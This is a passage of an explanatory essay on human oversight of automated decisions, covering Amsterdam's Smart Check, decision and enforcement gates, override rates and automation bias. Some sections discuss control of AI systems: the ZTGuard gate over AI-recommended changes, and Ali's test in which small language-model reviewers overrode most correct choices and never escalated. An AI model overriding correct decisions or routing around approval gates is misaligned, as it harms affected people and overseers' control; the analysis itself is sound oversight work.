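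A hard stop is easier to defend when a wrong block does little harm. Most repeat tests, for example, can probably wait longer than an urgent antibiotic. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes an earlier scheme that made doctors phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned to override only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years. That sum did not account for the doctors' time on the phone. The 3% may also understate how many blocks were wrong, because some doctors who needed a repeat test might have decided that the call was too much trouble.

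*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* proposes that alerts should interrupt in proportion to how critical the matter is. Strom's trial complicates this advice, since bleeding and going without the drugs were both serious dangers. The qualitative study's interviews show another reason hospitals may keep bad alerts. Administrators counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events, while the people who received the alerts wanted them to change treatment and improve patients' outcomes.

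Reviews don't settle how strong an alert should be. Powers and colleagues describe hard stops as increasingly common but sometimes problematic. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found mostly weak designs. Only 13 were randomised trials, and only two of those concealed which group the next participant would join. Of the 56 studies that compared results before and after an alert, 12 allowed for seasonal changes. A hospital that introduced an antibiotic alert in March could easily credit the alert for a fall in prescriptions caused by the end of winter.

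### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in two stages, one without consequences for applicants and one with them. Caseworkers check applications for irregularities and send suspicious ones to investigators. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this selection so that investigators would examine fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

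The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and any previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones the model selected. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that these checks had no consequences for the applicants. The test was close to shadow mode, although it used past applications and focused on false alarms.

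It found that the model wrongly selected 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, and that people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly selected as people with a Western one. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly select women and Dutch nationals. After the city reweighted the training data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

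In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 live applications. Sources differ on the dates, but the pilot began between March and June and ended by September. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly selected, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly selected than non-Dutch applicants. The number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. The city announced in November that it would end the project.

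Smart Check gave advice and never refused anyone's benefits itself. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. But investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and applicants may have to wait for much-needed payments during the investigation. A city official told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that more than half of investigations into applications find no wrongdoing.

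A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop the experiment in March 2022. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city can reply that caseworkers already screened everyone, with a bias it had measured. It went back to that process after the pilot. The pilot kept the city from permanently adopting a faulty system, but some applicants went through investigations as part of it, and they had less to gain from the experiment than the city did.

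### Why shadow results may not carry over

Lighthouse Reports attributes part of Smart Check's failure to a threshold that was too low for the real population. More than half of the cases in the model's training data had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers selected only about 7% of people. Lighthouse concludes that a higher threshold could have reduced the excess investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants were different, the city had changed the model, and the investigations now had consequences, so the results don't show which change mattered.

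It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its staff. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, making a comparison impossible. But Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, say a person examined each application at the same time. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city gave up this comparison, one of the main advantages of shadow mode, just when the results began to affect people.

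Even a model that stays the same can produce different results once staff see its output. The Wikipedia marks roughly tripled reverts at the lowest threshold without changing the edits themselves. In the benefits office, an official who sees a flag may search the file until he finds some small discrepancy, and the agency may then count the flag as correct. He may also trust the flag over the payslips, a tendency called automation bias, which a later section covers. The accuracy measured in the quiet test also no longer applies if the software doubles the number of investigations and the agency hires nobody, because each investigator then has half as much time per file.

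The public can also respond, but usually only after enforcement begins, because people don't react to a log that they don't know about and that doesn't affect them. Once deductions start, people paid every four weeks may declare both March paydays as income for the month to avoid a flag, even though the agency's rules don't require it. Someone who is hiding income may move to an employer who pays in cash. Others may not apply if they expect a visit from an investigator. The software would then be screening a different group from the one in the test, and the agency might record fewer suspected overpayments even if fraud had not fallen.

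Enforcement also removes some of the evidence the agency needs to notice its errors. A bank that only logs a suspicious payment can wait to see whether the customer reports a theft. If it blocks the payment, it may not find out whether the payment was genuine unless the customer complains. The benefits agency likewise learns little about unflagged files if its officials stop opening them. It could have officials decide a random sample of files without seeing the software's output, including some that the software would have passed. This would take staff time every month, but the agency could keep measuring how often the software wrongly flags or wrongly passes a file after the trial ended.

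## The policy gate and the record of each trigger

Once the benefits agency starts making deductions, its policy gate must block any recommendation from reaching the payment software without a decision. For each case, the agency keeps a *trigger record* showing which rule fired, on what data, who authorised the action and what followed. If the cleaner appeals, the second official can use it to find out why the software treated her other £480 as undeclared income.

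### Decision points and enforcement points

Network engineers separated deciding from enforcing to control who could reserve bandwidth. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) calls the place where a system makes policy decisions the *policy decision point*, and the place where it carries them out the *policy enforcement point*. When a router receives a request to reserve part of a link, its enforcement point passes the request to a decision point, often on a separate server. The decision point applies the rules and returns a decision that the router must follow.

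In the benefits agency, the payment software is the enforcement point, and the decision point is the step where the official approves or rejects the deduction. The model that proposed the £240 only supplies information, as the tax office does, so it is neither. But if the payment software accepts instructions from the model, the model becomes the decision point.

The router must contact the decision point even if a request contains no information for the rules to check. Otherwise, people could avoid the check by leaving information out. Likewise, a deduction that reaches the benefits agency without a rule number or an official's name should go to the gate and fail there. Yavatkar and colleagues also let the decision point change an earlier decision at any time. If the agency approves the cleaner's deduction on 10 April and finds the second payday on the 20th, it can cancel the approval before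 the payment run on 1 May. Stored approvals can also time out, so an old one doesn't stay in force after a communication failure.

A later standard, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), builds this split into a language for writing access rules. Its decision point can return four answers: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if no rule covers the request, and Indeterminate if an error prevents an answer. The standard does not define what a basic enforcement point should do with the last two. It also describes a *deny-biased* enforcement point, which refuses access unless the answer is Permit, and a *permit-biased* one, which allows access unless the answer is Deny.

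Suppose a server is down when the agency's software requests permission to deduct £60 from the cleaner's pay. A deny-biased enforcement point blocks the deduction, so she is paid in full, while a permit-biased one lets it through. If the software instead requests permission to pay her, the deny-biased enforcement point blocks her whole payment.

Missing data can also cause a failure without raising an error, because XACML by default treats a missing piece of data as an empty list. Suppose one rule permits deductions above the threshold and another forbids them if the payslips show two four-weekly paydays in a month. If nobody has uploaded the payslips, the search for two paydays finds nothing, the ban doesn't apply and the deduction goes through. The person writing the rule can prevent this by marking the payslips as required. If they are missing, the result is then Indeterminate, and a deny-biased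 enforcement point makes no deduction.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) sets out a version of the split for NIST, the US standards agency. According to CyberDefenders' *Zero Trust Architecture*, two of its three core components form the decision point and the third is the enforcement point. They communicate over a channel separate from ordinary traffic. In the benefits agency, the official's approval should likewise reach the payment software by a route that the model cannot write to.

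None of these designs requires a person, since a decision point can be a program. The agency could adopt all of them and still make decisions that count as solely automated under data protection law.

### Obligations and advice

XACML lets a rule-writer attach *obligations* and *advice* to a decision. The enforcement point must fulfill any obligations when it carries out the decision, but advice is extra information that it can safely ignore. Such advice differs from a recommendation, which comes before the decision.

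Under version 3.0, an enforcement point must refuse access unless it understands every obligation and can carry it out. Suppose the gate approves the cleaner's deduction on condition that the software stores the trigger record and sends her a letter explaining how to appeal. If the letter system is down, she gets her full payment. If the letter were only advice, the software could take the £60 without telling her.

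Refusals can carry obligations too, and a basic enforcement point denies a request only if it can carry them out. If the agency makes "record this refusal" an obligation and the record system fails, the standard is unclear about what happens to the deduction. A deny-biased enforcement point avoids this problem by refusing the deduction whether or not the refusal is recorded.

The standard does not define the obligations, so the people who write the rules and the people who run the payment software have to agree on what each one means. A programmer might take "notify the recipient" to mean adding a message to an online account that the cleaner never opens. OASIS's 2024 draft of version 4.0 merges obligations and advice into a single "notice" and uses a marker to tell them apart, so setting that marker wrongly would make the cleaner's letter optional.

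### The steps of a gate

Agbedo and Qu (2026), in *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, built a gate for security software called ZTGuard. It controls policy changes that an AI system recommends, such as blocking suspicious traffic, and the recommendation cannot put a change into effect by itself. A similar gate for the cleaner's file would have seven steps:

1. Identity: the gate confirms which official and which program are requesting the deduction. A request from the model's own account fails here.
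2. Evidence: the official attaches the payslips, and the gate checks that they cover March and show the dates of each pay period.
3. Permitted change: the gate compares the request with a list of allowed changes. The official may be able to deduct £60 a month but not to stop the whole payment.
4. Authorisation: the official approves or rejects the deduction and writes down why.
5. Action: the payment software makes the deduction and sends the letter.
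6. Check of the result: the gate reads the payment and the debt ledger to confirm that both show £60 for the right person.
7. Rollback: if they don't, the software restores the previous payment within a set time.

The cleaner's deduction should fail at the evidence step because her payslips show two four-week periods. But the two totals do differ by more than a fifth, so the deduction passes if the gate requires only proof of that difference.

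Authorisation has to be a separate step because a deduction can satisfy every rule and still be a bad idea. A recipient may owe the money but be in hospital, or may owe it only because the agency entered a figure wrongly. An Australian welfare system, described in a later section, left out the step for this kind of discretion.

The check of the result looks for partial failures. ZTGuard confirms that every firewall has reached the same state before it treats a change as complete. At the benefits agency, the payment software might take £60 without the debt ledger recording it, so the cleaner would pay and still owe £240.

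The software can roll back a change to a payment only if it saved the old amount beforehand. Rollback also works less well for people than for firewalls, because a refund can't undo a late rent payment.

### When enforcement pays

Software can do most of the gate's work, but reading payslips takes an official's time. Whether that time is well spent depends on how often the flags are right. Suppose the agency overpays 2% of its 100,000 recipients, and the software flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else:

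| | Overpaid | Paid correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags (24.6%) are right. The software wrongly flags a small share of the people whom the agency pays correctly, but correctly paid people outnumber incorrectly paid people 49 to 1.

Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *B* the benefit of a right deduction and *H* the harm of a wrong one. The average value of enforcing a flag automatically is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *B*).

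Suppose a correct deduction is worth £1,000, including the overpayments it prevents later, and an incorrect one does £3,000 of harm through late rent, debt and the work of correcting it. Automatic enforcement then saves money only if more than 75% of flags are correct. At 24.6%, it loses about £2,015 per flag, or £13.1 million in all.

If an official reviews each flagged file, stopping a share *r* of the wrong flags and keeping a share *s* of the right ones at a cost of *c* per file, the value per flag becomes *psB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*H* − *c*. In the table, each review costs £50, and officials keep 95% of the right flags unless they approve everything.

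| Arrangement | Right deductions | Wrong deductions | Value per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flags | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| Enforce automatically | 1,600 | 4,900 | −£2,015 |
| Official approves everything | 1,600 | 4,900 | −£2,065 |
| Official stops 60% of wrong flags | 1,520 | 1,960 | −£721 |
| Official stops 92% of wrong flags | 1,520 | 392 | about £3 |

An official who stops 60% of the wrong flags removes nearly two-thirds of the loss, but the agency would still do better to ignore the flags. To break even, he has to stop about 92% of the wrong ones without becoming much stricter about the right ones. If he reached 92% but kept only 70% of the right flags, the agency would again lose about £59 per flag.

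It may be easier to improve the software. With the official who stops 60% of wrong flags, review breaks even once about 58% of flags are right. If the number of right flags stays the same, the agency has to cut wrong flags from 4,900 to about 1,150. Counting pay in the weeks people earned it might remove a good part of those wrong flags. The official remains worth his cost until about 95% of flags are right, and above that automatic enforcement is the better option.

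These results depend heavily on whose losses the agency counts. If it ignores the cleaner's late rent and counts only £200 for handling a complaint, automatic enforcement appears to earn £95 per flag, even though recipients lose as much as before. Review appears to earn £124, so even an agency that counts only its own losses has some reason to keep the official, but much less reason to worry about the deductions he misses.

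The formula also treats all wrong deductions as equally harmful, although losing £60 does more harm to someone without savings. Some people would object to the whole calculation because they believe the agency has no right to take money from a person who doesn't owe it, however much it recovers from others. An agency that accepts this objection needs a stricter gate than one set at the break-even point.

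### How much power a reviewer should have

A reviewer can also spoil correct decisions. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested how much this depends on the reviewer's power. The reviewers were two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. In each task, they reviewed a choice among seven policies. The correct choice was the policy with the best total result among those that respected a limit protecting one party.

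Ali applied two rules to the same reviews. Under *broad override*, the reviewer's recommendation took effect whenever the software could read it. Under an *evidence gate*, it took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original choice broke the limit and that the replacement didn't. With broad override, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. The evidence gate blocked all of these changes by design, because a reviewer cannot prove that a correct choice breaks the limit. The experiment mainly shows how much damage the reviewers would have done without the gate.

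The gate also blocked useful changes. In another set of tasks about choosing public projects, some original choices respected the limits but were not the best available. Reviewers with broad override fixed many of these. With the evidence gate, the share of best answers in such cases was 51 percentage points lower for Qwen and 87.5 points lower for Mistral.

Ali then gave the reviewers an explicit choice to keep the decision, replace it or escalate it. Qwen kept all 48 correct decisions, but also 19 of 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. Neither model escalated anything. These were small models on artificial tasks, so the rates don't transfer to officials in a benefits office. The results are still a reason for an agency to measure how its reviewers handle correct recommendations as well as wrong ones.

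An agency that copied the evidence gate would also have to choose its default carefully. In Ali's experiment, the original choice stood if the reviewer's evidence failed. If the official had to prove the software wrong before rejecting a deduction, the cleaner would lose £60 whenever her payslips were missing. The agency should instead require evidence for the deduction and leave her payment unchanged if there is none.

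### A gate for groups of cases

An agency could also decide which groups of cases are safe to automate. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, propose a gate that does this for Reddit, where they work. One AI model recommends approving or removing a post. A second model, the auditor, checks whether the written rules support that decision and whether they would equally support the opposite one.

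The gate would allow automatic enforcement only in communities where the rules support at least 90% of the model's decisions and at most 15% are ambiguous. A community also needs at least 25 decisions in the sample. In all other communities, people would make every decision. The researchers applied these limits to past decisions from 270 communities. They report that the gate would automate 78.6% of decisions and reduce the share that the auditor judged "indefensible" from 5.66% to 2.72%.

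They call this a 64.9% reduction in risk, but a fall from 5.66% to 2.72% is a reduction of 52%. The published figures fit a different calculation, in which automating fewer decisions also counts as reducing risk, so a gate that automated nothing would get a 100% reduction. If you multiply the share of communities that pass the gate by the error rate in them, and compare the result with a starting rate of about 6.1%, you get the claimed reduction for every version of the gate in the paper.

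The difference matters because someone still has to make the remaining decisions. Full automation would make 566 indefensible decisions in every 10,000. The gated software would make 7,860 of those 10,000 decisions, about 214 of them indefensible, and pass the other 2,140 to people. The model would have got about 16% of those 2,140 wrong, but nobody measured whether the moderators would do better. The counts of communities are also hard to reconcile. O'Herlihy and Català place 165 of the 270 communities, or 61%, in the group suited to automation, but elsewhere report that 77.4% meet the gate's limits.

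Reddit has not used the gate, and the researchers chose its limits using the same communities they report results for. The auditor that supplied the verdicts was also an AI model. When 121 people rated 30 of the cases, their ratings agreed fairly well with the auditor's (a correlation of 0.66). But the auditor sometimes changed its verdict on the same case. The researchers gave it 100 disputed cases 1,000 times each, and in 44 of them it judged the decision indefensible in 10% to 90% of the runs.

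A gate that tests decisions against the written rules cannot catch a bad rule, so a decision can also be defensible and still wrong. For example, if the benefits agency's rule told recipients only to "declare income for the month", an auditor might find that the rule supported the cleaner's deduction.

It can help find a vague rule. The researchers audited the same 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large community, against three versions of its rules. With only the headings, 18.2% of decisions were ambiguous. The share fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and to 7.4% with the full text, including examples and exceptions. The benefits agency might settle many disputed files by adding a worked example about four-weekly pay, which would cost much less than hiring more officials.

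The agency could use a similar gate to automate deductions only for groups whose flags are nearly always right, perhaps people with one employer and monthly pay. But someone in that group could still face a wrong deduction if their employer paid February's wages late.

### The ZTGuard test

Agbedo and Qu tested their gate in 36 simulated scenarios. They ran each scenario twice with the same data, AI recommendation and planned faults, once through the gate and once through a script that imitated a human operator. The scripts ranged from cautious to hasty.

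The researchers scored each run for "control" on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was the average of four parts: whether the change could be traced from the records, whether the records showed who made it and on what evidence, whether they were complete, and whether the system undid a failed change within a minute. The gate averaged 0.972 and the scripts 0.720. The gate scored higher in 26 scenarios, the two tied in nine, and the scripts scored higher in one.

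All the gate's lost marks came from two scenarios. In one, it correctly blocked a change from someone who had not proved their identity, but it kept no record of the attempt and scored 0.25. A gate can set a time limit for recovery but can't make a failing system meet it, and in the other scenario a slow connection delayed the rollback to about 121 seconds. The scripted operator took longer, about 144 seconds.

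The researchers also scored the two arms by different rules. For example, they judged completeness on the gate's last record but averaged it over all the operator's log entries. They later removed two of the differences in how they scored tracing, which changed no result, but they did not align the rest. The gap of 0.252 therefore doesn't measure the gate's effect alone.

The measure also favours the gate, since three of its four parts concern record-keeping, which the gate was built to do. The gate led by 0.5 on tracing changes but only 0.056 on undoing them. The researchers used no human operators or real firewalls, picked the scenarios themselves, and did not test whether the AI's recommendations were right. The study gives some evidence that a gate can keep better records than a loosely scripted procedure, but none that it would stop a wrongful deduction.

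### What the trigger record contains

ZTGuard's records have seven fields: the time, the actor, the policy, the state before, the state after, a pointer to the evidence and the outcome. A benefits agency needs a few more, because someone may have to explain the decision to the recipient months later. The cleaner's record might contain:

| Field | If the official approves the deduction | If he refuses it |
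|---|---|---|
| Time | Dates of the flag, the approval and the payment run | Dates of the flag and the refusal |
| Actor | The official and the program that made the deduction | The official, or the program if the gate refused by itself |
| Rule | Its number, version and threshold | The same |
| Data | £480 declared, £960 reported, and the source of each figure | The same |
| Recommendation | Recover £240 in four payments | The same |
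| Evidence | The documents he opened | The payslips for both pay periods |
| Reason | Why he accepted the flag | Two paydays in March, each for four weeks' work |
| State before | Full housing support | Full housing support |
| State after | £60 less on 1 May | Full housing support |
| Outcome | Letter sent, payment and ledger match | Flag closed |
| Later changes | Any appeal, repayment or rollback | Any new attempt to make the same deduction |

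The record should include the figures themselves as well as a link to them. If the employer corrects its report in June, the official hearing the appeal would follow the link to the new figure, which would not explain the original deduction. The record should also include the rule's version, because the agency may have changed the threshold by the time of the appeal (a later section covers who should own the threshold).

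The record should include refusals, even though they don't affect the recipient's payments. With the official who stops 60% of wrong flags, the agency makes 3,480 deductions and refuses 3,020. If it records only the deductions, it can't see that officials gave four-weekly pay as the reason for hundreds of refusals, and it will keep sending them the same false flags. It also can't see whether someone has repeatedly tried to make deductions without permission. Agbedo and Qu recommend recording refused attempts after their own gate failed to record them.

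But a full record of refusals also lists people the software wrongly suspected. An official who sees three closed flags on the cleaner's file may be quicker to believe a fourth. The agency could hide closed flags from the officials who decide new cases, and delete those flags once they are no longer needed to find errors or hear appeals.

### Which disagreements to count

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is a self-assessment for those institutions, not a test of legal compliance. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people, the checklist proposes that more than one person review each case independently and that the institution document how often the reviewers agree and disagree.

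The disagreement rate compares two people's decisions, whereas an override rate compares a person's decisions with the system's. Suppose two officials review the same 200 flagged files and reach different decisions on 40 of them. Their disagreement rate is 20%, which may mean that the rule is unclear or that one of them is less careful. If both approve all 200, the rate is zero, but they may have done so without checking any of the payslips in the files.

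The checklist therefore also proposes that institutions record and analyse every override, and track how often people override the system and how many errors they detect. It further proposes auditing a fixed share of the decision logs, such as 10%, with both favourable and unfavourable outcomes in the sample.

The error detection rate is closest to *r* in the cost calculation. The checklist gives no formula for it, but the agency could estimate the rate by having a specialist recheck a random 10% of its flagged files. Those 650 files would include about 490 wrong flags, enough to estimate *r* to within about four percentage points. To find any of the 400 overpaid people whom the software never flagged, the agency would also have to sample unflagged files.

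Planting errors gives a quicker estimate. The EDPS recommends introducing simulated anomalies, if this can be done without affecting anyone, and measuring how accurately and how fast the operators respond. The benefits agency could mix 50 invented files with a second March payday into the official's queue. If he stops 30 of them, he has caught 60% of that type of error, though he may do better or worse on others.

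The checklist also warns against using reviewers to compensate for a bad system. If people often have to step in to prevent harm, the EDPS considers the system unfit for use until the institution has fixed the problem. The checklist doesn't define "often", but an official at the benefits agency would have to reject about three in every four flags.

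## How often people depart from an algorithm's recommendation

Staff in real services depart from their software much less often than the invented agency's official would need to. Spanish police officers followed a domestic violence tool in 95% of cases, according to an external audit cited in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, departed from their software more often, investigating only 66% of the calls it had marked for mandatory investigation, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Neither figure shows whether the staff were right, because that depends on how often the software was wrong.

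### Automation bias and selective adherence

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers call it an error of commission if the official approves the cleaner's deduction although her payslips show two paydays, and an error of omission if he overlooks a real overpayment because the software didn't flag it.

People can also ignore good advice, often after seeing the software make a mistake. This tendency is called *algorithm aversion*. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task affects whether aversion or automation bias is stronger. Research on automation bias has mostly used tasks with an answer that a person could find, such as diagnosing a fault, while research on aversion has mostly used predictions, such as sales forecasts. The benefits official can find the answer in the payslips, so he is probably more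 at risk of trusting the software too much than too little.

Experts are also prone to automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience. Telling people to be careful may not help much either. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. But the EDPS points to evidence that people rely on a system less blindly if they have seen it fail during training. The benefits agency might therefore do better to show new officials cases the system flagged wrongly than to remind them to read the payslips.

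Experiments do not always find automation bias. In one, participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. A second experiment had the same result. Participants may still have weighed the advice poorly, since they could have trusted both sources too much.

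The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype is called *selective adherence*. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, so replacing the software with a human adviser might not solve the problem. Because the experiment was about teachers, it can't show how often caseworkers would do the same with real files.

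An overall override rate can hide selective adherence. Suppose the software flags 500 people from each of two ethnic groups and is equally accurate for both. The official rejects 75 flags in one group and 25 in the other. His overall rate is 10%, but he gives one group the benefit of the doubt three times as often. The agency would see this only if it counted overrides separately for each group.

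### Override rates in Spain and Poland

Officers agree with VioGén, the Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, 95% of the time. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect their trust in the tool, but says it also raises questions about whether they exercise their own judgement. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish an officer who considers the victim's account and reaches the same assessment as the software from one who accepts the assessment without thinking.

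Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. The officers' job was to oversee the system, and they were not obliged to follow it.

Polish job centres discouraged overrides without forbidding them in law. Between 2014 and 2019, they used software to sort unemployed people into three categories. According to GISWatch, a civil society report, the software scored each answer from 0 to 8, and the resulting profile determined what help a person could apply for. Advisers had the formal authority to override a profile they thought was wrong.

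Overriding the software was difficult in practice. The EDPS reports that advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when or how to override it. The way the software presented its results also made it hard for them to judge whether a category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

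A low override rate in such an office would therefore be poor evidence of automation bias. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, notes that earlier research focused on the cognitive limits that lead people to rely too much on software. It finds that policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology also shape how frontline staff oversee a system.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many unemployed people out of labour market programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. This made the software's mistakes more serious, because if an adviser left a wrong profile in place, the person had no formal way to get someone else to reconsider it.

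### The fault in Allegheny County

The best evidence that staff can catch errors comes from an accident involving a tool that Allegheny County introduced in August 2016 for its child-welfare hotline staff. These workers decide whether to *screen in* a call, which means sending it for investigation. The tool uses records such as those on past welfare contact, criminal justice and behavioural health to estimate the risk that the authorities will place each child outside the home and the risk that someone will call the hotline about the child again. The worker sees only the highest score, on a scale from 1 to 20, across both risks and all the children involved.

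If the placement score for any child was 18 or more, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval. Workers could investigate a call with a low score without that approval.

The county later discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from bad data because its database queries wrongly returned zeros for certain inputs, such as indicators of a family's history. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were much too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made. They used records from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls without a score and calls on which workers had no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse, which left 11,802 cases.

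The workers' choices became more closely aligned with the scores after the tool was introduced, although they investigated about 45% of calls both before and after. Among calls whose recalculated scores qualified for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong:

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
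| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, but the correct score was too low for it | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, all other cases | About 30% |

Workers overrode 34% of all the mandatory labels and 43% of the wrong ones. The gap between correct and wrong labels is somewhat wider than these figures suggest, because the 34% includes the wrong labels. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, for example, workers would have overridden about 32% of the correct ones.

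The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Calls that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when the fault had lowered the placement score by more than 12 points. The investigations also tended to support the workers' choices. When the worker saw a score of 11 to 15 that was too low, investigators accepted more than half of the families for services, compared with 15% of other families in that range. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the highest range.

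Workers could have produced these results without noticing the fault. A worker could have listened to a worrying call, looked up the family's history and decided to investigate without giving the score much thought. Her decision would then match the correct score because both reflected the same history. This still protects the child from a bad score, but it doesn't require the worker to recognise that the software has failed. Workers overrode 43% of the wrong labels, but this did not lead anyone to tell the county to check its database.

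The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so departing from it was not necessarily a mistake. Workers investigated about 45% of all calls, and some wrongly labelled calls would have deserved an investigation for reasons the tool did not consider. The 57% figure therefore doesn't show that workers missed the error in 57% of the wrongly labelled cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked for differences by race. Among calls that qualified for the mandatory label, investigations rose for both Black and White children after the tool came into use, and slightly more for White children. They found no sign that workers followed the tool in a way that would worsen existing racial disparities.

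Workers in Allegheny County were unusually well placed to catch errors. They could still open the original records, which contained the correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both factors probably helped, but they could not test this because they were studying past decisions. Staff hired after the tool was introduced might depend on it more. The official at the invented agency has a different disadvantage, because the payslips are in a separate system and he has three minutes per file.

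### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Suppose two benefits offices each receive 1,000 proposed deductions and override 50, a rate of 5%, the same as the Spanish police's. In Office A, the software is usually right and the officials look for its mistakes. In Office B, the software is often wrong and the officials override one proposal in twenty at random so that their override rate looks acceptable.

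| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 240 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 45 | 12 |
| Right ones overridden | 5 | 38 |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 10 | 266 |

Office A's review reduces wrong outcomes from 50 to 10. Office B's review increases them from 240 to 266 because its officials override 38 correct recommendations and fix only 12 wrong ones.

The cost calculation for the policy gate used *p* for the chance that the software is right, *r* for the share of wrong recommendations that officials stop, and *s* for the share of right ones that they keep. The override rate is:

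(1 − *p*)*r* + *p*(1 − *s*)

Review improves accuracy only if officials correct more mistakes than they introduce by overriding correct recommendations. The override rate counts both kinds of override together, so an agency that knows only that its rate is 5% can't tell whether review makes its decisions more or less accurate.

Setting a target for overrides would not solve this, because a high rate is no more reassuring than a low one. If the agency told Office B to raise its rate to 10%, the officials could reject twice as many files at random and produce 292 wrong outcomes.

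### Testing whether anyone checks

The agency can find the missing quantities by changing what its officials see in some of the files.

The agency can plant errors to estimate *r*, as the EDPS's later checklist recommends. Security screening does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed each one, so the test also gives them practice. The sample has to be fairly large, because an official who stops 30 of 50 planted errors could plausibly have a true rate from about 46% to 74%. The agency should also plant recommendations it knows to be right, because otherwise an official who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

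Officials may also learn to look for the type of error that was planted, such as a second payday, and miss other types, such as an employer reporting the wrong person's wages.

A *blind second review*, in which another official decides the same file without knowing the first official's decision, can find such mistakes. The EDPS calls this a parallel version of the "four-eyes principle" and contrasts it with a sequential version, in which a second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. The agency should also hide the software's recommendation for this review, since two officials who see the same £240 may both defer to it.

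Suppose the first official approved 190 deductions. If the second official, working only from the payslips, would have made 185 of them, the software is probably right most of the time. If the second official would have made only 110, either official or the software could be wrong, and a third person would have to settle a sample of the disagreements.

The agency can also have an official record his decision before he sees the software's recommendation, and then let him revise his decision. Suppose his first decision matches the recommendation in 70 of 100 files and his final decision matches in 95. The recommendations led him to change his decision in at least 25 files, and the agency can check the payslips to see whether those changes corrected mistakes or introduced them. If his first decisions had already matched in 95 files, automation bias would explain little of the high agreement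 rate.

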